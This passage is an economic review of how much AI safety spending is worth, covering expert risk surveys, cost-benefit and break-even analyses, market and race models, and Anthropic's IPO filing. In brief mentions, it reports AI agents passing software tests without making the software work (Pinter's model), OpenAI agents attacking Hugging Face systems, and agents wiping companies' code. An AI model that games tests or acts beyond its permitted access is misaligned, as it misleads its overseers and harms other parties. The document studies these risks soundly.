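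Other groups give very different figures. Fifty-nine people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasters in an earlier tournament put extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Even with the highest and lowest 5% of answers excluded, individual estimates in that tournament ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

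There is no neutral panel of experts to settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the main ideas in AI safety. People who know those ideas often entered the field because they were already worried about the danger, so their higher estimates can't be attributed to knowledge alone.

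Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe in the five years to late 2030 if companies and governments added no further safeguards. A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would count as a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. An analyst who put the 21.5% into Jones's model would be treating a loss of just over $100 billion as equivalent to human extinction.

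The survey also gives weak evidence that experts overstate small probabilities. Even assuming what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, these estimates would imply a more than 70% chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it would probably still surprise many of these experts.

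### Can the price of small risks be used for extinction?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people have. Jones partly accounts for this, because people in his model become more reluctant to pay as their consumption falls, but he doesn't account for the difference between consumption and income. A life worth 180 years of American consumption is worth only about 116 years of GDP per person, so stating the result as a share of GDP overstates it by about half.

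Multiplying a price per life by the whole population also assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as that many separate deaths. It could be worse, because it would end every family, language and project that people expect to outlive them. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) suggests that the public may consider it less bad. She tests this using the example of asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

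Chevalier estimates that the US spent, at a generous count, $3 billion on planetary defense over ten years, and that this removed about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of an asteroid wiping out its population. That is roughly 4,000 expected lives saved at about $750,000 each, compared with $7.5 million per life in Jones's model. If Americans valued their lives at a tenth of Jones's figure, then, with the units corrected, the risk from AI would have to exceed about 24% for any spending to be worthwhile.

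But people can pay far less for something than it is worth to them. A parent who buys a $20 bicycle helmet might have paid much more for the same protection, so the price doesn't show how much the parent values the child's life. Chevalier's figure measures how much Americans value their lives only if more money would have bought more protection at the same rate, an assumption she states and questions. She also suggests that voters may misjudge very small risks, and that countries may leave the work to each other because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI.

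Lashkari asks about catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as permanent mass unemployment or a small group seizing power. The value of a statistical life can't be used to price these. An estimate based only on deaths leaves them out, although some safety work, such as securing a model's weights, might help prevent them.

### How far the Covid comparison holds

The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP when people stayed at home during the pandemic to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones suggests that a larger risk from AI might justify giving up at least as much to reduce it.

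The comparison makes large sums seem less strange, but it is weak evidence for any particular sum. Jones concedes that the 4% may not have been the right amount. In 2020 he and two co-authors calculated that Americans would pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. The actual loss of 4% was a seventh of that, partly because staying at home prevented only some of the deaths.

People could also see the benefit of acting, because death counts came out daily and anyone who stayed at home reduced their own risk straight away. Chevalier points out that a country could give its vaccines to its own citizens first, whereas safety research that prevents extinction protects every country, including those that paid nothing. Lashkari suggests climate change as another parallel and puts US spending on mitigation and prevention at 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP. However, AI researchers have no unit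 for measuring what a year of interpretability research achieves, while climate scientists can measure how much carbon a wind farm avoids.

### The missing measurement

No experiment has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. A direct test would need many copies of the world, some with the spending and some without. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk by 50%, a round number in the middle of the possible range. Gan likewise built his scenario from what he calls "risk judgments".

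Saeri and colleagues' survey is the closest thing to an expert estimate of effectiveness, because experts rated the danger with and without mitigations. For dangerous capabilities, their estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% without mitigations to above 10% with them, a reduction of at most a little over half. The experts did not estimate what the mitigations would cost, so nobody can calculate the reduction per dollar from their answers.

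A large willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophe doesn't show how much safety research would lower the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even a risk of about 1%, the bottom of the range of expert estimates. The paper concludes that the world is spending far too little on safety research. That doesn't follow from willingness to pay alone, because a sick person who would pay $1 million for a cure should not pay it for a treatment that does nothing.

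The shape of the curve relating spending to risk reduction matters as well as its height. Jones says in his slides that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. At his baseline, that sum would lower the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points, which would be worth about $26 billion to Americans at the value of life in his model. But we can infer little about the first $100 billion from the effect of spending a year's GDP. Suppose a few cheap measures, such as better security for model weights and screening of DNA orders, removed 0.1 percentage points for $100 billion, and further spending achieved much less. Americans would gain about $2.3 trillion, even if a whole year's GDP still removed only half of the removable risk. The case for the first $100 billion therefore depends on whether such measures exist.

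It is also unclear what the money would buy. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. If so, the cost is mostly benefits lost through delay, not government spending. Lashkari similarly points out that most of the measures researchers have proposed would also affect the pace of AI development, while safety spending in Jones's model leaves it unchanged.

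### The case for government spending without future generations

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one particular program would be worth its cost, rather than how much spending would be best. Philosophers known as longtermists argue that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because so many people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is unsuitable for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk. They instead try to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending.

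Their program covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The program lowers that person's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
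2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the cost. The benefits are over 20 times the costs with a value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely.

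They defend the 0.1 points by imagining a huge number of possible worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, and call this a low bar. It does seem low for the whole program, because it needs to remove only about a twentieth of the decade's total risk, which they estimate at 1.85%.

A program can pass the test as a whole even if part of it fails. Suppose the first $100 billion lowered the risk by 0.09 points and the other $300 billion by 0.01. The first part would be worth $581 billion and the second only $65 billion, so a sensible government would fund the first and refuse the second. The $646 billion is the value of the whole program, but the decision to spend each further dollar depends on what that dollar adds.

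Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They can defend the pandemic spending without forecasting extinction, because pandemics like Covid happen about once a century and another could cost $16 trillion. AI has no comparable record of past disasters. Still, its share of the spending is small enough to pay for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

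Comparing their assumptions with Jones's shows where the real disagreement lies.

| Assumption | Spending | Cut in risk, in percentage points | Cost of a cut of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | $31 trillion (one year's GDP) | 0.25 | about $10 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $400 billion | 0.1 | $400 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | $400 billion | 0.5 | $80 billion |

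Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions and about $2.3 trillion on Jones's. Those values differ by a factor of less than 4, while the estimates of what the cut would cost differ by a factor of about 125. With either value, the spending fails a cost-benefit test at the first cost estimate and passes at the other two. Some of the difference in cost is real, since preventing pandemics is a better understood problem than controlling superintelligent AI, but all three cost estimates are judgments.

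### Charities that save a life for $5,000

A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a discussion of Jones's work on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times less than $10 million, so donors might save far more people by spending the same money on malaria nets.

The $10 million figure is what Americans will pay to save one of their own lives, while $5,000 is the lowest cost of saving a life anywhere in the world. A government that refused every safety measure costing more than $5,000 per life saved would have to abandon most of its rules on roads, aircraft and drinking water.

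A fair comparison uses the cost per life saved for both the charity and safety work. Shulman and Thornley's program would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each on their cautious assumption, or 25 million at $16,000 each on their preferred one. At Jones's baseline, spending a year's US GDP would save about 20 million lives at $1.5 million each. The charities are cheaper in every case. A donor who trusts these figures and wants to save as many living people as possible should give to the charities first.

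The objection is weaker when a government is spending the money. The program costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves, which is a good price by the standards US agencies already use, and malaria nets would save hardly any Americans. Charities also could not spend hundreds of billions of dollars at $5,000 per life, because they would run out of people whom nets and vaccines can save that cheaply. The commenter grants that the comparison changes if the survival of future generations counts.

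### Harms that nobody has thought of

All these calculations begin with a probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that even this step is doubtful for advanced AI, because nobody can list the harms that need probabilities. Regulators who assess a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. With AI, some of the worst outcomes may be ones that no analyst has imagined, in which case, Carpenter and colleagues write, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning".

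Insurers often model disaster losses as the number of events in a period multiplied by the cost of each. If an event happens once in 200 years on average and costs $200 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An insurer can't estimate either number for an event nobody has described. Past losses don't help much, because people tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen.

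A defender of Jones could fairly say that, for the size of the risk, his model needs only the chance that everyone dies, by whatever route. People can bet on whether a football team will lose without listing every way it could concede a goal, though they have seen thousands of matches. The argument works less well for the effectiveness of safety work. A filter that blocks questions about viruses reduces the danger from engineered viruses but does nothing about a route to disaster that its designers never considered. To say what share of the total risk the filter removes, an analyst needs some idea of the other routes.

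To improve the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The teams would repeat the exercise regularly so that fewer harms go unimagined. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, insurers were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind strength specified.

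The total from such an exercise covers only the stories someone has written, so it will miss some of the danger. A vivid story can also seem more likely than it is, which is one reason to keep the underwriters separate from the writers. But the method could begin to supply the number that Jones had to assume. Underwriters could price the same story with and without a particular safeguard, and the difference would be an estimate of what that safeguard is worth against that one catastrophe.

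## Who pays for safety and who gains

Knowing exactly what a safeguard is worth would not be enough to predict whether a company will buy it, because much of the benefit may go to people outside the company. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, only $5 million of which would have fallen on the company. The company would lose $5 million by buying it, even though society as a whole would gain $40 million.

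A company can also gain more from safety work than society does. If a better safety record would bring it $20 million in profit from a rival's customers, the company will spend $10 million to get that record, even though most of its gain is the rival's loss. So a company's estimate of its own benefit can be lower or higher than the total benefit to society.

### What companies gain, and what anyone has measured

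| Gain to the company | What would measure it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A better product | Customers' choices between versions | Customers preferred InstructGPT, but OpenAI put no dollar value on this |
| Customer trust | Sales and renewals after an audit or a failure | Apparently no estimate for a frontier AI company |
| Fewer failures | Refunds, repairs and lost sales | Reports of incidents, rarely with their costs |
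| Lower liability | Damages, settlements and legal fees | Some cases, but not the ones that safety work prevented |
| Cheaper insurance | Premiums with and without a safeguard | Apparently no such comparison |
| Fewer disputes with regulators | Fines, legal fees and blocked sales | Some fines, but not the ones that companies avoided |

The gain in the first row has the best evidence, but even that evidence does not measure it in money. The other gains are hard to measure because they are things that did not happen.

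Safety work also benefits others, including people who never bought the product. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better containment would have benefited Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's safety budget. Rival developers also gain from published research, such as the early work on training from human feedback.

### Insurance and liability as measures

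Insurers have a direct reason to work out how much a safeguard reduces losses. If passing an audit cuts a company's premium from $10 million to $8 million a year, the company saves $2 million a year, and the insurer presumably expects claims to fall by a similar amount.

But a premium reflects only the losses that the insurer has agreed to cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. If safety work lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, society as a whole would save an expected $100 million a year. An insurer with a $300 million limit would save $3 million of that, so the premium would reflect 3% of the benefit. The premium would reflect none of the benefit of preventing harms that the policy excludes. In late 2025, several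 large US insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies.

Damages are also a poor measure of harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information about a refund. That is a reasonable estimate of one customer's loss, but the total damages the airline paid for such mistakes would understate the harm to all its customers, because few people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

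### How much safety a market supplies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, and each firm negotiates a fee for access. The firms then add safety training of their own and decide how much to sell.

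Accidents enter the model as part of the cost of each sale:

cost per sale = *a* + *b* / *n*^*β*

Here *n* is the amount of useful safety training data, and *β* is how quickly more data helps. The term with *b* is the cost, in lost reputation or fines, of accidents that more data can prevent. Everything else is in *a*, including the cost of accidents that no amount of data would prevent.

Each firm adds data until the next batch costs as much as it saves. If *β* is 1, the amount it collects is proportional to the square root of *b*. A firm that pays for a quarter of the preventable harm it causes will therefore collect half as much safety data as one that pays for all of it.

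Competition pushes investment up because safety training lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from rivals, which the firm counts as a gain. Suppose five firms do their own safety training, *β* is still 1, and their products are halfway along Tsoy's scale from unrelated to identical. By the paper's formulas, the firms collect 53% more data than would maximize the industry's total profit, but about 3% less than would be best for the firms and their customers together. If the products are more alike, at 0.8 on the scale, the firms collect about 9% more than would be best for both groups together.

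The provider is more likely to invest too little, because its training helps every firm but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The firms as a group would be willing to pay for more training, but each one bargains separately.

If a regulator shifts some of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the AI provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety stays at the same level. An AI company's legal costs could therefore rise sharply without anyone becoming safer. Adding new liability does raise investment if safety training can prevent the accidents, but otherwise it makes the whole business less profitable and investment falls.

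These comparisons leave out the harm that customers suffer and firms don't pay for. In the model, counting that harm can raise the best level of investment, but it lowers it when training can't prevent most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations a year and each does 10 cents of harm, or $100,000 in total. Safety training cuts the harm to 9.5 cents per conversation, but it also lowers the firm's costs and prices, so people have 10% more conversations and total harm rises to $104,500. With the same increase in conversations, cutting the harm to 5 cents would have lowered the total to $55,000.

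This doesn't make a case for less safe chatbots. A tax on conversations would reduce use directly, without making each conversation more dangerous.

Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that AI does not let one of them drive out the rest, and that regulators enforce rules perfectly. The model leaves out catastrophes and uses no data from measured accidents. It can show whether a policy raises or lowers investment, but not whether actual spending is too low.

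### A danger that firms share

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a danger that firms create together. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, writing in a personal capacity. In the model, firms install computing capacity and hand it to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks the owners don't want, such as passing software tests without making the software work. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance that every firm loses part of its output at once.

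Each owner is one small firm among many, so it takes the chance of a common loss into account but ignores its own effect on that chance. Owners also ignore that they bid up wages when they all expand. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so the agents divert more. In one numerical example, the market installs 1 unit of capacity, while the best amount for society is 0.86 units. At 1 unit, the benefit to society of a little more capacity is only about 70% of its cost.

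A charge on AI capacity is a possible remedy, but in an economy with two sectors, its effect depends on which sector pays. The table shows the effect of a very small charge, per unit of charge, in Pinter's example of software and consumer devices.

| Charge on | Change in diverted capacity | Change in human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices only | +0.024 | −0.007 |
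| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

In this example, the software agents divert 61% of their capacity and the device agents divert 0.25%. A charge on devices reduces their supply, which makes software relatively plentiful and lowers its price. Useful software work then pays less, so the software agents divert even more of their capacity.

Charging both sectors is the safer choice for a regulator who can't tell them apart. It raised welfare in all 27 variants that Pinter tried. But the gain is small. A charge equal to 10% of the average cost of installing more capacity raises welfare as much as a 0.047% rise in everyone's consumption would.

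In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks on their agents, such as hidden tests. If all firms do more checking, the agents do more useful work and wages rise, which cancels part of the benefit. Without the shared danger, firms would spend slightly too much on checks. With it, they may spend too much or too little, but moving a little money from AI capacity to checking raises welfare. So the amount a firm diverts from expansion can matter as much as the size of its safety budget.

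To get plausible inputs, Pinter asked four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%. Two of their more pessimistic scenarios imply yearly chances of 68% and 83%. Because these figures are guesses by AI systems about AI systems, no government could use them to set a charge. Pinter says that setting different rates for different sectors would require precise calibration, and suggests measuring how much capacity agents actually divert.

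### The race between two companies

In both models, firms take the pace of AI development as given. In practice, the companies that build frontier AI choose that pace, and each has to consider what its rivals will do.

Suppose two companies would earn $10 billion each if both were careful. If only one rushes, it earns $15 billion and the other earns $5 billion. If both rush, neither gains an advantage. Each company that rushes has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits. The table shows expected profits in billions of dollars.

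| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 10, B 10 | A 4.5, B 13.5 |
| A rushes | A 13.5, B 4.5 | A 8.1, B 8.1 |

A earns more by rushing whether or not B rushes, and the same is true of B. Both therefore rush and earn $8.1 billion, although they would have earned $10 billion if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes.

The public's losses don't appear in the table. If a disaster would also cost everyone else $1 trillion, a company that rushes alone adds $3.5 billion to its own expected profit and $100 billion to the public's expected losses.

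The companies behave differently if the danger is greater. If the danger from each company that rushes is 40%, A earns $9 billion by rushing alone and $10 billion if both stay careful, so it has no reason to rush if it trusts B to be careful. If B rushes, A earns $3.6 billion by rushing too and only $3 billion by being careful. Each company therefore wants to do what the other does. Above 50%, neither company would rush, whatever the other did.

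A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that people apply that name to AI too readily. The 40% case supports this, because neither company is tempted to betray a careful rival. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research in which one company's credible commitment to go slower leads its competitors to slow down too. Such a promise from A would work in the 40% case, but in the 10% case B would take A's customers.

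A company's incentive to be careful depends partly on how much of the danger it bears itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which unsafe development earns a company more in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that it will lose its own winnings. This gives the company a selfish reason to be careful even if its rival can't be harmed. Real AI companies, however, can pass much of the danger on to other people.

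### Protection when others stay unprotected

A's care is also worth less when B is careless. At a danger of 40%, A's care raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 60% to 100% if B is careful, but only from 36% to 60% if B rushes.

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described this problem in 2003 using the example of airlines. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that didn't screen it. The greater this risk, the less each airline gains from its own screening. Pinter notes that trouble at one firm can similarly spread to others through shared computer systems, even if no AI agent intends harm.

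The same applies to misuse. A filter that keeps Claude from answering dangerous questions about viruses does little to stop someone who can get the answers from a rival's model.

An analyst therefore can't measure a safeguard's benefit at one company and multiply it by the number of companies. In the example, when B is rushing, A's care raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 24 percentage points. Doubling that gives 48 points, but if both companies are careful, the chance rises by 64 points, from 36% to 100%.

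### When rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. As in the table, the companies race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high, and either outcome can last when the risk is in between.

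An example with invented numbers shows where the limits come from. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and safety research moves half as fast as full-speed progress. Profits grow by 4% a year if both companies race and by 2% if both slow to the pace of safety research. Racing gains each of them 2% a year, so they will race if the yearly danger is below 2%. A company whose rival races regardless would give up 5% a year by slowing down, so it will slow down only if the danger is above 5%.

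Faster safety research lowers both limits. If it moved three quarters as fast as capabilities, they would fall to 1% and 2.5%, because companies would give up less by waiting for it. Safety research would then also make rivals more willing to slow down, a benefit no company could measure from its own records.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company that races in private can build a lead before its rival finds out. With the 3% yearly danger and 6% discount rate used above, the companies can stay at a slower pace as long as neither can hide its progress for more than about nine years. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about eleven months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking progress inside the companies. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI could then be valuable even if it never finds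 a dangerous model.

The companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if companies also counted society's losses. In their example, two selfish companies would accept almost a 2% chance of disaster every year, or about 18% over a decade, for slightly faster growth. The model doesn't show how much anyone should spend on safety research, because it treats the speed of that research as fixed. Nobody has fitted the model to real companies either.

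### How Anthropic describes safety to investors

A company that sells shares has to tell investors what could go wrong, so Anthropic's S-1 offers some evidence of how the company sees safety. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. They include a warning, which Nolan quotes, that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

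Safety is also a selling point. On the cover page, Anthropic presents its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It adds that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose most of the directors. But the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

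Mowshowitz also infers from the filing that Anthropic sees a slower pace as a disadvantage it will accept only if the whole industry slows down too. By his account, the company's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Yet five weeks after filing, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for other companies to slow down. Either its view changed or the filing was a poor guide to what it would do.

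Nolan also lists the Pentagon among the risk factors, which makes safety a political risk. Anthropic's safety rules gave the Pentagon a reason not to buy from the company. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

The length of the warnings is weak evidence of how large Anthropic thinks the risks are. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits by shareholders who lose money, and adding another page of warnings costs almost nothing. Chakravorti proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. That document would be more useful for estimating the benefits of safety work, especially if it had to include numbers.

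### What spending can reveal

Economists often infer what something is worth from what people pay for it. Anthropic spends roughly $1.4 billion a year on computing power for safety research. If it cared only about profit, that would imply that it expected the last dollar to bring in about a dollar. Suppose its only gain is avoiding its own share of the harm that the research prevents. The same spending would then imply that the last dollar prevents about $10 of harm if that share is a tenth, and about $1,000 if it is a thousandth.

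We can't infer the value of all a company's safety spending from the value of the last dollar. Anthropic may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, since it has a legal duty to consider other people and its founders say they worry about catastrophe. If one company spends twice as much as another, it may face twice the danger, care more about the danger, or pay more for the same research.

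Researchers could learn more from a change in what companies have to pay for. If one state made AI companies fully liable for a certain kind of accident and a similar state did not, researchers could compare how safety spending and accidents changed in each. The difference between the states' changes in spending would show how much companies respond to liability. Dividing the same difference for accidents by the one for spending would give a first estimate of how many accidents each extra dollar prevents, though only for accidents that happen often enough to measure.

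## Break-even tests and other ways to decide without a full estimate

A government that has to set a budget this year can't wait for researchers to measure how many accidents each dollar of safety work prevents. But it usually knows roughly what a program will cost. A break-even analysis divides that cost by the loss from one failure:

failures to prevent = cost of the program ÷ loss from one failure

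For a single disaster that may never happen, the same division gives the cut in probability that would cover the cost.

### What US guidance recommends

OMB tells federal agencies to use break-even analysis, which it also calls threshold analysis, when a rule has important effects that they can't price. Under the 2003 version of OMB's manual, Circular A-4, agencies work out how small the unpriced benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

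The 2003 version came back into force in February 2025, when OMB withdrew its 2023 revision. The revision had applied to proposed rules since March 2024, but to most final rules only since January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Kenkel, who had told OMB that the draft departed from standard benefit-cost analysis, notes that the reversal came through an executive order. The reversal also restored the higher discount rates of 3% and 7%, which raise the break-even threshold for benefits that arrive late.

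Circular A-4 covers rules, while Circular A-94 covers government spending, such as a research program. OMB revised both in 2023, and Robinson observed in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that OMB had not withdrawn the A-94 revision at the time of writing, despite the similarities between the two documents. A safety rule and a safety research program could therefore face different tests even if they addressed the same danger. Robinson adds that the costs of federal spending are less visible than those of rules, because people can't easily connect a particular program with their taxes.

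### RAND's two studies

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, applied break-even reasoning to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025). They asked what would have to be true for measures against AI harm to justify their costs, rather than predicting how much harm AI will do. They modeled their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The scenarios' costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more (Jackson 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*).

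Jackson's later paper concentrates on the middle of that range. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If so, a program that prevents no failures can still pay for itself by limiting the damage. A $10 billion program of backups and recovery plans that halved the cost of every $5 billion outage would break even after four outages.

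RAND's second study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), is a break-even analysis of a $10 billion research program under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The program would be large by current standards, since CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

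A program of this size would break even if it prevented two computer failures costing about $5 billion each, roughly the estimated cost of a recent one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion.

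The break-even threshold can also be calculated from deaths prevented. At $10 million per life, the program's $10 billion cost equals the value of 1,000 lives. There are about 340 million Americans, so the program would also break even if it reduced the chance of all of them dying by about 3 in a million (1,000 ÷ 340 million).

The table extends the calculation to other disasters. The first and third losses are illustrations.

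| Disaster | Loss | What $10 billion must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | $100 million | Prevent 100 of them |
| Outage like CrowdStrike's | $5 billion | Prevent two |
| Attack that kills 3,000 people | $30 billion, counting only the deaths | Lower the chance of one by 33 percentage points |
| Death of all Americans | $3,400 trillion | Lower the chance by 0.0003 percentage points |

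These thresholds assume that the benefits arrive as soon as the government spends the money. If the outages would have happened ten years after the spending, the program has to prevent three of them at a 3% discount rate and four at 7%. The loss per outage is also uncertain. Parametrix's estimate leaves out small firms and everyone outside the United States, but it probably includes some transfers, such as fares that stranded passengers paid to another airline.

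The threshold for deaths is even more sensitive to such choices. It rises from 3 in a million to about 15 in a million with a value of $7 million per life, a 7% discount rate over ten years and a catastrophe that kills five in every nine people. But someone who thinks the program would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000 would approve it at either threshold. The method's main attraction is that people can disagree about many of the inputs and still agree on the decision.

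### Would the program reach the threshold?

Preventing two outages may be impossible if AI rarely causes outages of that size. A faulty update, not an AI system, caused the CrowdStrike outage, so it is evidence of how much a large failure can cost but not of how often AI will cause one. The table shows how much the program would have to achieve over ten years at different rates of AI-caused outages.

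| One $5 billion AI failure every | Failures in ten years | Share the program must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| year | 10 | 20% |
| 2 years | 5 | 40% |
| 5 years | 2 | 100% |
| 10 years | 1 | Can't break even |

Those are the failures that would remain after companies had done their own safety work. Companies have good reason to prevent outages that cost them billions, so that number could be small. Research also takes time to reach products. If its results helped only in the second half of the decade, the program would have to prevent 40% of failures in those years at the highest rate and 80% at the next highest.

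Jackson gives some reason to expect many failures. He lists recent incidents in which AI agents wiped companies' code and AI-assisted changes disrupted Amazon's services. He also cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But he places the incidents so far at the low end of the cost scale, and his four scenarios for the future are hypothetical. Neither the incidents nor the survey gives a yearly rate for $5 billion failures.

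The evidence on effectiveness is even thinner. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report a RAND survey in which 24 US experts on AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were not very optimistic that any of the measures would lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and by the end they had become more skeptical that most were feasible.

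The experts thought the most promising measures were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also considered comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. The outside audits that six companies agreed to in December 2026 are consistent with this view, since they followed from voluntary commitments.

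The experts rated measures partly on desirability and feasibility, so a low rating doesn't show that mandatory audits would fail to prevent accidents. Feasibility matters to a campaigner choosing what to lobby for. If an audit law would prevent four large failures but has a 10% chance of passing, lobbying for it prevents at most 0.4 failures on average. Legislators voting on the same law should count all four failures as its benefit.

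The survey covered only laws and policies, and $10 billion of research might do better or worse. Such ratings also can't provide the percentages the break-even table requires.

### Another use of the money

A program that only breaks even returns one dollar of benefit for each dollar spent, and the government may have better options. *The Composition of Federal R&D Spending and U.S. Productivity Growth* (Sytsma and Scott, 2026) finds that increases in spending on basic research produce the greatest returns of any kind of federal research, mainly by raising productivity. Suppose $10 billion of basic research would produce $30 billion of benefits. To match that, a $10 billion AI safety program would have to prevent six CrowdStrike-sized outages instead of the two needed to break even, or lower the chance that all Americans die by about 9 in a million.

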